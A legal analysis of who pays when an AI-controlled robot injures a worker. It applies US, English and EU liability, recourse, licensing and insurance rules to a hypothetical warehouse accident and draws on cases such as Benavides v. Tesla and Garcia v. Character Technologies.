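An employee injured at work in the United States normally receives workers' compensation, which covers medical costs and part of the lost wages but not pain and suffering. In return, the employee usually cannot sue the employer, with narrow exceptions that differ between states. A worker employed by the warehouse operator would therefore usually have to sue another company, most obviously the integrator, the fine-tuner or the developer. A visiting delivery driver could sue the operator as well.

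The worker can bring a negligence claim against any of them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. The developer therefore owes this duty even to a worker it has never dealt with. Courts treat a breach of a safety statute or of the industry's usual safety practice as strong evidence of carelessness. This helps the worker most against the integrator, because there are published limits on contact between robots and people but none for sets of training recordings.

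Product liability is the other route. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of strict rules and rules that resemble negligence, in proportions that vary from state to state. They found little case law on whether software is a product, and the most common answer was that it is one only when it is part of a physical product. The robot with its model inside is thus a product, but the base model that the developer published separately may not be. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. That reluctance would hinder a claim against the developer more than one against the integrator, which sold a machine.

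When a worker claims that a design was defective, Florida's courts use two tests, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which business groups filed in support of Tesla. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

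The warehouse replays suit the second test well, because each reference version is an alternative design. The correct speed limit cut the collisions from 800 to 300 per 1,000 replays, and the ordinary recordings cut them to 100. The integrator and the fine-tuner could still argue that a slower robot would move too few boxes to be worth buying. The worker has no alternative design to show the jury in the case against the developer, because the engineers never built a robot with a different base model.

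The worker can also claim that a supplier gave inadequate warnings. This may be the worker's best claim against the fine-tuner if it never told the integrator that its recordings contained no examples of slowing down near people. The integrator could have tested for the problem, but it never received the recordings and so could not see what they lacked.

American courts can sometimes infer a fault without an explanation of what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave Axios the example of an autonomous vehicle that runs a red light, which may be enough by itself. A robot that drives into a person in plain view is similar, but it shows only that the robot was faulty, which doesn't help a jury choose between the companies that trained its model.

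### When is the supplier of a component liable?

American courts do not hold a supplier liable merely because someone built its part into a dangerous machine. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out two situations in which the supplier is liable. In the first, the part itself was defective and caused the harm. In the second, which can apply even if the part itself was not defective, the supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

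Megan Garcia brought the case after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. She sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google, where the founders had previously developed language models. Google asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that the complaint did not identify any part of the app as Google's.

The court refused in May 2025. At that stage, it had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. The court accepted that Google could have supplied a component because she alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, and had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. It wrote that an allegation that the app merely used technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough. On the second route, the court relied on her allegation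 that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips and cloud service. It contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with a carmaker, and the judge had found that working together was not enough.

The court also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the other company's wrongdoing and substantial help with it. She pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its own models and to services it had adapted for Character Technologies. A robot developer could face a similar claim if it actually knew, rather than merely should have known, that a particular customer was selling dangerous robots and gave that customer tailored help.

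Google maintained that it had made no part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had tested the allegations. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the dispute, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy of CNN reported that the agreement included Google and the founders, that the defendants had settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The ruling on components is one trial court's view of what a complaint must contain, and other courts are free to disagree.

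In the warehouse case, supply would be easier to prove than in *Garcia*, because the fine-tuner started from the developer's actual weights, but a defect in those weights would be much harder to prove. The worker might prefer to argue that the developer took part in the integration, but a developer that only posts its weights for download has not helped design anyone's robot. A developer that runs the model on its own servers and adapts it to the integrator's arm is more like Google as Garcia's complaint describes it.

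The fine-tuner is somewhere in between. It would have a good defence if it trained the model to the integrator's order and delivered it, since the seat company did much the same. The defence would be weaker if its engineers also helped set up the robot in the aisle. Unfortunately, this rule means that a supplier that helps its customer test the complete robot takes a greater legal risk than one that delivers the model and gives no further help.

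### *Benavides v. Tesla*

An American jury has divided fault between a driver and the maker of an automated system. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

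Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, and McGee settled with them separately. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom allowed the claims for defective design and inadequate warnings to go to trial, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025) reported. The plaintiffs alleged that Autopilot was defectively designed because it worked on roads for which it was unsuited, did not make sure that the driver was watching the road, and did not brake for obstacles outside the car's lane.

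In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how the jury's figures became the judgment.

| | Jury's figure | What Tesla has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Angulo | 70 | 23.1 |
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's death | about 59 | 19.5 |
| Punitive damages | 200 | 200 |
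| Total | about 329 | 242.6 |

Tesla's share of the compensation is 33 per cent of about 129 million dollars. The punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, are against Tesla alone, so McGee's 67 per cent share of the fault does not reduce them.

McGee's percentage could still matter for the punitive damages. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that Florida law caps them at three times the compensation Tesla itself has to pay, or about 128 million dollars. Three times the compensation before the reduction would be about 387 million, and the award would fit under that cap. On Tesla's reading, the driver's fault reduces both the compensation Tesla owes and the punitive damages. Tesla also argued that the federal constitution limits the punitive damages to its share of the compensation, or about 42 million.

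Tesla mainly argued that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. That admission means his inattention was a but-for cause, but an accident can have several. Tesla argued more persuasively that the missing features might have made no difference to a driver who was overriding the car, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided the crash. It called the plaintiffs' expert opinions on this question speculative.

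A swap test could have answered only part of that question. Engineers can simulate whether better brakes would have stopped the car, but they cannot rerun the drive with McGee trusting Autopilot less to see whether he still reaches for the phone. The warehouse case is easier to test because the operator contributed a line of text, which engineers can change before running the robot again.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot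 crash verdict* reported, and the business groups filed theirs the same day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page lists the appeal as pending. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can refile it.

The case also shows why injured people need access to the logs. According to Electrek, Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have certain crash data, but an outside researcher retrieved them. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. In its August motion, Tesla had called the alleged cover-up a false narrative and said the court had found no bad faith.

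Like McGee's foot on the accelerator, the warehouse operator's words "without stopping" are a user's command that works against caution. The integrator will say, as Tesla did, that the machine only obeyed. The comparison is imperfect because McGee could see the road, or could have if he had looked up, while the person who wrote the prompt may have been nowhere near the aisle when the worker bent down. The jury also never had to divide Tesla's 33 per cent between layers of software, because Tesla built both the car and Autopilot.

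### What happens to a share that nobody can collect?

Juries do not have to explain their percentages. The Restatement (Third) of Torts suggests that they consider how risky each party's conduct was, including what the party knew about the danger, and how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm. Because these factors cover carelessness as well as causation, a jury that had seen the Shapley shares could still assign the integrator more than the 25 per cent its controller setting received.

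Suppose an American jury assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the integrator, 30 per cent to the operator, 20 per cent to the fine-tuner and none to the developer. The operator is immune from the lawsuit because it employs the worker. Of the 1,000,000 euros, 600,000 are for economic losses such as medical costs and wages, and the rest is for pain and suffering. The worker's claim against the integrator and the fine-tuner depends on the state's rule about joint and several liability.

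| Rule | Example | Integrator and fine-tuner together owe |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pays only its own percentage | Arizona, Florida | 700,000 euros |
| Full liability for economic losses, own percentage for pain and suffering | California | 880,000 euros |
| Full liability for each company | Massachusetts | 1,000,000 euros |

The table leaves out workers' compensation, part of which the worker usually has to repay from any damages. Texas has a different rule, under which a company is liable for the full sum only if its share of the fault is more than half. Under that rule, the worker would be owed 700,000 euros with these percentages. If the jury moved one percentage point from the fine-tuner to the integrator, the integrator would owe the full million.

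Where each company pays only for its own percentage of fault, the integrator and the fine-tuner can reduce what they owe by blaming the operator, even though the worker cannot sue it. Florida's Supreme Court allowed this in *Allied-Signal v. Fox* (1993), and California's allowed it for pain and suffering damages in *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992). The operator may not be in court to defend its prompt, and the integrator's lawyers would have good reason to stress the words "without stopping" to the jury.

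Most states also reduce the damages by the worker's own percentage of fault, and many bar a negligence claim once that percentage passes 50. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still generally bar the claim if the worker was careless at all, so a worker there could recover nothing for negligence if the jury blamed them even slightly for bending into the aisle.

### Lawsuits over robots

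Lawsuits over robot injuries have so far named fewer of the parties behind the robot than an engineer would. Trudy Perez, a parking attendant at Arizona State University, sued the delivery-robot company Starship Technologies over an accident in September 2023, when she was 73. She says she was walking behind one of the company's six-wheeled robots when it suddenly reversed and knocked her down, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). The police report, as described in Carey's *Can You Believe It?* (2026), says the robot reversed again and hit her while she was on the ground.

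Perez claims both strict product liability and negligence. Her complaint describes the self-driving software and the sensors as defective but does not distinguish between parts of the software. It also names an unidentified remote operator, because Arizona requires companies to have someone who monitors such robots and can take control. She alleges that the operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. These are different causes, and a log that separated the software's commands from the operator's would show which allegation is right.

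Starship blames Perez's own negligence, earlier injuries and a third party, according to Carey. The third-party defence helps Starship more in Arizona than it would in Massachusetts, because in Arizona each company pays only its own percentage and juries can assign fault to someone outside the lawsuit. Perez was at work when the robot hit her, and she is suing the robot's supplier, as one would expect under the workers' compensation rules.

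Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, sued both Tesla and the robot maker FANUC in September 2025. He says he was helping take apart an industrial arm at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, when it struck him with the force of a roughly 8,000-pound counterweight, as Manufacturing Dive reported. He seeks $51 million and blames both the arm's design and its deployment, according to Plant Services' *Tesla targeted by $51 million lawsuit; worker alleges he was knocked out* (2025). Tesla asked the court to dismiss the claim against it, arguing that workers' compensation was his only remedy. If the court agrees, FANUC will face the claim alone.

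Neither Perez nor Hinterdobler named a separate model developer or fine-tuner as a defendant. Hinterdobler didn't because his dispute is about a conventional robot arm and how people handled it. Perez's lawyers may not yet know who supplied what inside the robot. Cortright (2026) reports in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* that a cyclist in New Jersey has also said he plans to sue Uber and an autonomous-vehicle company over a collision with a robot.

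An employment suit against Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, could matter to someone injured later. Gruendel, a former safety engineer, says the company fired him in September 2025, days after he warned its chief executive about the robots. VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired after warning* reports his account of a malfunctioning robot that cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door. If a Figure robot injured a worker in a similar way, his complaint would be evidence that the company knew of the danger, which is relevant to negligence and punitive damages.

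### New American laws and bills

A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the warehouse, this would stop the fine-tuner from arguing that nobody is responsible for a movement the model generated autonomously.

AB 316 leaves other defences in place, so a company can still argue that it did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was at fault. The developer, the fine-tuner, the integrator and the operator can therefore keep blaming each other, and those arguments were always better than pointing to the machine's autonomy. Few courts would have accepted autonomy as a complete defence anyway, so the law probably spares injured people from having to rebut that defence more often than it changes the outcome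 of their case.

A more ambitious bill in Congress is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would make AI systems products under federal law and let injured people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. That would help the worker by removing the doubt about whether the base model is a product. A company that uses an AI system would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The fine-tuner's new weights look like a substantial modification. The operator's two words don't fit either category as easily, because the operator changed no software and probably thought it was using the robot properly.

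In autumn 2026 several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Their main concern was cyberattacks by AI agents and other misuse. A law about misuse might not cover a robot that hits someone while doing its ordinary job.

### English law: foreseeability and the worker's own fault

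England has few decided cases on harm from AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has tried to fill this gap with a legal statement on how the existing private law of England and Wales applies to such harm. The statement does not bind courts, but in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, Pinsent Masons predicts that it will be highly influential.

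According to the taskforce, a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is and how closely someone supervised it or should have. Nobody could have predicted the exact path of the arm in the warehouse, but any company that knows people will be nearby can foresee the kind of accident in which a fast arm hits a person.

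The developer would rather rely on the taskforce's view of misuse. According to the taskforce, a company is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company had the power to prevent the misuse and should have done so. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the company to be liable. This helps the developer of a general base model, but only against claims about bad actors. The operator who typed "without stopping" wanted a clear aisle, which is close to ordinary use.

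Contributory negligence is carelessness by the person who suffers the harm. Under a 1945 statute, an English court can reduce that person's damages by as much as it thinks just and equitable, given their share of the responsibility. The taskforce sees no reason why this should not apply to AI, for example when a user ignores the system's warnings or fails to step in when errors first appear. The warehouse worker did neither, but if the operator sued the integrator in negligence for its broken shelving, the prompt would be a good reason to reduce the operator's damages.

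British judges give reasons for their percentages, but the percentages are still imprecise. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a Scottish case, a car hit a 13-year-old girl who had stepped out from behind a school minibus. On the same facts, the first judge put 90 per cent of the responsibility on her, the appeal court 70 per cent and the UK Supreme Court 50 per cent. Judges consider both how blameworthy each side was and how much its conduct contributed to the harm, and reasonable judges weigh these differently.

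### The warehouse worker in England

An English employee can sue the employer for negligence, so the operator is a much more useful defendant in England than in the United States. The worker could argue that the operator should have checked what "without stopping" would do in an aisle where people work. English law also requires most employers to insure against such claims, so the worker can reasonably expect a judgment against the operator to be paid.

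Under the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, if an employer provides equipment with a defect that is wholly or partly a third party's fault, and the defect injures an employee, the injury counts as the employer's negligence too. The integrator's excessive speed limit could therefore make the operator liable even if the operator's own prompt had been perfect. The worker would still have to prove that the integrator was at fault, but would not have to sue it.

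As under the EU directive, the worker can demand the full sum from any company liable for the injury, less a deduction for the worker's own fault. The worker would therefore not lose the 30 per cent assigned to the operator in the American example.

Strict product liability comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the EU's 1985 directive. The Act makes the integrator liable if the robot was defective. The EU's new rules on disclosure and presumptions do not apply in Britain, so the worker has to prove the defect and the causal link without their help. The Act covers goods and electricity, and it is doubtful whether a model that the fine-tuner delivered as a download counts as goods. The robot clearly does, so the integrator is again the safer one to sue.

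The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, began a review of these rules in 2025, partly because of software and AI. Until Parliament changes the Act, an English worker with a strong case against the fine-tuner would be wise to base it on negligence and ask for the training records early.

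## How do the companies divide the loss among themselves?

Once the integrator has compensated the worker, it can try to recover part of the money from the other companies. Lawyers call this recourse, or contribution in English and American law. According to Penningtons Law's *AI liability enters the real world*, contracts will probably remain the main way to divide responsibility along AI supply chains, and companies will often argue about negligence where their contracts don't address the issue.

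### Recourse without a contract

Article 14 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive lets a company that has paid the injured person claim against others that are liable under the directive. National law determines how much it can recover. The fine-tuner or the developer owes anything under this article only if its own model was defective. The directive does not list the operator among the liable parties, so an integrator that has paid would need another ground in national law to claim against the operator, usually the operator's carelessness.

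In Germany, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the government bill for the new product liability law, makes each company's share depend on the circumstances, especially on who mainly caused the damage. The government explains that the manufacturer best able to avoid the defect should ultimately bear the cost. In the warehouse, these two criteria point to different companies. The fast recordings account for the most collisions, but only the integrator could test the finished robot, and it could have corrected the speed limit in a minute.

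The operator's prompt also matters when the companies divide the loss. The integrator cannot use it to pay the worker less, but the German government notes that this restriction does not apply among the liable parties themselves.

Austria's existing law, as given in JUSLINE's *§ 12 PHG Rückgriff*, mentions fault as well as causation, which is better for the fine-tuner. It could also help a company that doesn't know whom to pursue, such as an integrator with an unlabelled base model. If nobody can identify the business that owes recourse, each earlier supplier of the product owes it instead, unless that supplier names the manufacturer or its own source within a reasonable time.

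Under a 1978 statute, English courts award whatever contribution is just and equitable given each party's responsibility. The company that paid normally has two years to claim contribution from the others. In Arizona and Florida, a company usually has little to recover because each one generally pays only its own percentage of the damages.

### The bill for the warehouse accident

Suppose the integrator pays the worker the full 1,000,000 euros and a court then divides that sum among the companies according to their Shapley shares. No law prescribes these shares. A court could treat them as evidence of who caused what, adjust them for fault or ignore them.

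| Situation | Fine-tuner pays | Operator pays | Developer pays | Integrator is left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recourse | 408,000 | 321,000 | 25,000 | 246,000 |
| Contract caps the fine-tuner's liability at 100,000 | 100,000 | 321,000 | 25,000 | 554,000 |
| Law protects the operator from recourse | 408,000 | 0 | 25,000 | 567,000 |
| Cap and protection together | 100,000 | 0 | 25,000 | 875,000 |

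The developer's 25,000 euros correspond to the safest robot's 20 collisions. Charging this amount to the developer is only an assumption, because the replays are consistent with any share from zero to about 340,000 euros.

The cap in the second row more than doubles the integrator's loss. It binds only the two companies that agreed to it, so the worker could still claim the full sum from the fine-tuner if the fine-tuned model was defective. The fine-tuner would then need to recover the amount above the cap from the integrator, and a simple cap may not entitle it to that. A careful fine-tuner therefore also asks for an indemnity, a promise to reimburse it for claims by third parties.

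English courts accept such promises between businesses even when someone has died. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a firm hired out an excavator with a driver, whose carelessness killed a man. The firm was liable to the man's widow, but the Court of Appeal let it pass the cost to the customer under the hire contract because this did not reduce her compensation.

The third row is realistic when the worker is the operator's own employee. In many countries, the law that shields an employer from its employee's lawsuit also makes it difficult for other liable companies to recover from the employer. German courts have traditionally reduced the worker's claim against an outside company so that it doesn't bear the protected employer's share. It is doubtful whether they can still do this under the directive, which forbids reducing a manufacturer's liability because a third party also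 contributed. Many American states bar ordinary contribution claims against employers but enforce an employer's written indemnity, so an integrator selling there should ask for one in the sales contract.

The integrator can end up paying more if it has agreed to cap the fine-tuner's liability than if the fine-tuner is bankrupt. Under Germany's general rules on joint debts, the remaining debtors share what an insolvent one cannot pay. If the fine-tuner could pay nothing and the other three split its part in proportion to their own, the integrator would bear about 415,000 euros. With the cap, it bears 554,000 euros, because the operator and the developer have no reason to pay for the integrator's concession.

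### Small makers of software

Under Article 12(2) of the directive, a manufacturer that builds software into its product cannot recover its loss from the software's maker if the maker was a small or micro enterprise when it put the software on the market and the manufacturer waived that right by contract. The EU defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of no more than 10 million euros. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a large developer cannot qualify by publishing its model through a tiny subsidiary.

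If the warehouse fine-tuner is small enough and has such a waiver, the integrator bears 654,000 euros of the loss. The waiver binds only the integrator, which is the fine-tuner's customer. The worker can still sue the fine-tuner, and the developer could pay the worker and then claim against the fine-tuner.

Covington (2025), in an update from August 2026, reports that the German and Slovak drafts leave this rule out. The German government considers it superfluous because companies can already waive recourse, as long as the injured person's rights stay intact. That is mostly right, and it means large suppliers can obtain waivers too. But German courts can strike out unfair standard terms even between businesses, so a small fine-tuner would be safer if a statute backed its waiver. Hungary has kept the rule but uses its own national definition of small enterprises, according to CMS's *Transposition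 Time Updates*, so the same company could qualify in one country and not in another.

### What the model licences contain

Many integrators never negotiate with the developer. They download a model or open an account under standard terms. Three examples show how much these terms vary.

Hugging Face released SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, under the Apache License 2.0, a common open-source licence. NVIDIA released Cosmos Reason, a reasoning model for robots, under its own Open Model License. Google opened an earlier version of its planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, to developers through its Gemini API, where its general API terms apply. The table uses the 2025 wording of NVIDIA's licence and the 2021 wording of Google's API terms.

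| Terms | Banned uses | What the supplier owes the user | What the user must reimburse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache License 2.0 | None | Nothing, unless the law requires it or the supplier agrees in writing | Claims that arise because the user gave its own customers a warranty |
| NVIDIA Open Model License | Uses that conflict with NVIDIA's rules on trustworthy AI | Nothing, with similar exceptions | Third-party claims related to the user's use or distribution of the model |
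| Google API terms | Activities where a failure could lead to death or injury | At most the fees of the previous six months | For business users, claims arising from misuse or from breaking the terms |

All three also disclaim warranties as far as the law allows. An integrator therefore can't bring a warranty claim against the developer because the model made the robot move too fast, unless the developer promised in writing that it wouldn't.

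The Apache terms make the developer's 25,000 euros hard to collect. The integrator could argue that recourse is a right under product liability law and so falls outside a clause about damages from using the software. The argument might succeed in a country where courts read exclusions narrowly, but few companies would go to court for 25,000 euros.

NVIDIA's indemnity goes further, because it can send money in the opposite direction, back to the developer. If the warehouse developer had used the same clause and a court ordered it to pay the worker because the base model was defective, it could claim the money back from the integrator or the fine-tuner, whichever had accepted the licence. Even if better tests showed that the base model accounted for 340,000 euros of the loss, the developer might end up paying nothing. This arrangement is difficult to defend on safety grounds, since the company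 that could correct the base model for everyone would have less financial reason to do so. NVIDIA can reply that it gives the model away and doesn't control the machines people put it in.

NVIDIA's licence also ends automatically if a user disables a safety guardrail in the model without replacing it with a similar one. A fine-tuner could do this without noticing. Losing the licence would expose the fine-tuner to a claim by NVIDIA, but would not compensate anyone who was hurt.

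Google's terms combine a ban with an indemnity, so an integrator that breaks the ban may have to reimburse Google for the resulting claims. If Google were liable to the integrator instead, its liability would be capped at a low amount. An integrator that had paid 3,000 euros in fees over six months could recover at most 3,000 euros, however serious the accident. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

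Several licences can apply to one robot. The code of OpenVLA, another open robot model, is under the permissive MIT licence, but its weights derive from Meta's Llama 2, so Meta's conditions also apply to the weights. A fine-tuner should read the licence of the model from which its base model was derived before it makes promises to customers.

None of these terms reduces the warehouse worker's product liability claim. They determine only which company is out of pocket afterwards.

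### Insurance

An insurer will often pay the worker and take over the integrator's recourse claims, with all their weaknesses. If the integrator agreed to the 100,000-euro cap, the insurer bears the 554,000 euros, so it has good reason to ask for the supply contracts before setting a premium.

Ordinary liability insurance has long covered injuries by machines, so it fits robot accidents quite well, but new AI exclusions make that cover less certain. Since January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, has offered clauses that exclude injuries arising from generative AI from cover under general liability policies. The clauses define generative AI broadly, as a model trained on data that can create content or responses. An insurer could argue that a robot's movement is a response to an instruction. The integrator would answer that motor commands are nothing like the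 definition's examples, such as text and images. Insurers can choose whether to add these clauses, so two integrators with the same robot may have quite different cover.

In 2025, W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. The warehouse fine-tuner might be more exposed than the integrator, because software firms often buy professional cover rather than product liability cover, and professional policies commonly exclude bodily injury even without an AI exclusion. A firm that has only sold software may not realise that it now needs product liability cover.

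In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) urges insurance brokers to check existing policies, because the new law may create gaps in businesses' cover from 9 December. Reed Smith advises companies to check exclusions, territorial limits and requirements about contractual indemnities, and Product Law Perspective (2026) adds the longer periods for claims to that list. For example, an injury that takes 20 years to appear could lead to a claim long after the fine-tuner has cancelled its policy.

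Standard German liability insurance conditions exclude claims to the extent that a contract extends them beyond what the law imposes. An integrator that has agreed to indemnify the developer may therefore have to cover the developer's losses with its own money.

Some insurers now sell cover for AI, and they examine the system first. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla, which sells policies backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, assesses the customer's model, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Insurers developed these products more for software errors than for moving machinery. For the warehouse robot, an underwriter would do better to ask for the risk assessment, the controller's speed settings, a record of who can change the standing prompt, and replays with a person in the aisle.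 Any of these might have revealed a fault before the accident.

### Six parties and a robotic arm

*Liability Allocation in Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Shaik, 2026) describes a dispute in which every party had an excuse. Shaik writes that in 2024 a robotic arm in a German car plant misjudged how a component was lying, and the resulting collision injured a line operator.

| Party | Why it denied liability |
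|---|---|
| Robot maker | The arm met its mechanical specifications |
| AI vendor | The vision model reached the accuracy in its contract |
| Integrator | It had followed the vendor's configuration guide |
| Plant operator | It used the safety protocols the integrator had recommended |
| Component supplier | The part was within tolerance |
| Insurer | The policy excluded "autonomous decision-making errors" |

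Shaik writes that the worker's claim took 14 months to resolve. He names no plant, company or court, and there is no known independent record of the accident, so the case is better treated as an illustration than as a precedent. The long wait is also odd, because Germany's statutory accident insurer would normally have paid the worker regardless of fault. A long dispute among the companies would be more typical if the insurer were trying to recover its money.

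Even so, the excuses are realistic, and they could all be true at once. If a contract requires a vision model to be right 99 times in 100, the model can misjudge one part in every hundred and still comply. Somebody has to plan for those errors, but nobody in the story seems to have been made responsible for this by contract. The insurer's exclusion is the most worrying for a robot that runs on a learned model, because nearly everything the robot does could count as an autonomous decision.

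Shaik proposes to divide liability by three principles: who could have prevented the harm, who could have anticipated the failure, and who knew about limitations that the others did not. He wants companies to write these principles into their contracts and insurers to cover the resulting shares. In the warehouse case, the first principle counts most against the integrator, which set the last limit before the motors. The third counts against the fine-tuner if it knew about the missing examples of slowing down and did not tell the others.

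The principles are sensible, and under them a supplier's silence would count against it, unlike under the Shapley shares. But they do not produce percentages, so the companies would still have to agree on weights. A developer that can offer its model on standard terms, with a full disclaimer and an indemnity in its favour, has little reason to start that negotiation. A large robot maker might be able to insist on it, but an integrator with a dozen employees probably could not.

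## Who should pay when the cause cannot be proved?

The companies in the warehouse case could argue about their shares of the bill because engineers had replayed the accident. Suppose instead that an update overwrites the robot's software before anyone has copied it. The prompt and the speed limit are still on file, but without the replays nobody can prove which faults caused the accident. Someone still has to bear the cost of 1,000,000 euros. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, count this kind of uncertainty among the social risks of AI with a body. Their example is a highly autonomous surgical robot that removes a healthy organ by mistake.

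### Many hands and the nearest human

The problem is older than AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He thought citizens should still judge each official by their own contribution.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, which he called the responsibility gap. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold can change the rules by which it acts. In that case, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them, according to a passage quoted in *Liability for Robots* (2021), an economic analysis of robot accidents.

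Several parties contributed to the warehouse accident, but there is little gap in responsibility. The robot did not learn on the job to move fast. The fine-tuner chose the recordings, the integrator set the speed limit and the operator wrote the prompt, so each controlled something that mattered. The worker lacks proof of what effect each choice had.

When many people share control, the person nearest to the machine often gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Similarly, *Liability for Robots* reports that American courts have mostly held airlines, rather than the autopilot's maker, liable for autopilot accidents, partly because pilots have a duty to watch the system and override it. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety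 driver but not the company.

The employee who typed "without stopping" and the worker who bent into the aisle are the people closest to the warehouse accident. They should not have to pay for it just because their conduct is the easiest part to understand.

### Negligence, with help on causation

Most scholars of AI liability want a stricter rule than negligence. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main rule for developers of large general models, mostly because it applies so broadly. American product liability applies to products sold or distributed commercially, but a duty of reasonable care also applies to a developer that gives its model's weights away without a commercial motive or lets a thief copy them. Negligence also lets a court consider a model's benefits to people who never pay the developer.

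Another argument for negligence is that it can give a company more reason to take care than strict liability does when the company cannot pay the full damages. A fine-tuner with assets of 300,000 euros loses all of them whether the damages are 600,000 or 1,000,000 euros, so under strict liability it gains nothing from a precaution that only reduces the damages from the higher amount to the lower. Under negligence, the same precaution might persuade a court that the fine-tuner was careful, and it would then owe nothing. Ramakrishnan makes this argument about catastrophes and very large developers, but it also applies to small companies.

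Gabriel Weil, another law professor, objects that negligence requires too much proof of causation. Someone injured by an untested model must show that a safety test would have prevented the injury, which is hard to do for an opaque model.

Ramakrishnan replies that American courts have often relaxed this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident then happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. This would help the warehouse worker a good deal, because a speed limit near people exists to prevent the type of accident that happened, in which a fast arm hits someone. The worker could make the same argument about the prompt.

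The inference is less useful against companies further up the chain, because it starts from a careless act, and it is doubtful whether the fine-tuner committed one. The worker would have to argue that the developer acted unreasonably by releasing its model without testing whether it slows down near people. Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer carelessness from a model's clearly flawed behaviour alone. But when three companies have shaped that behaviour, the jury still has to decide which of them was careless. Without the replays, the integrator would probably pay, and so would the operator where the law allows the worker to sue it. The fine-tuner might pay, and the developer probably would not.

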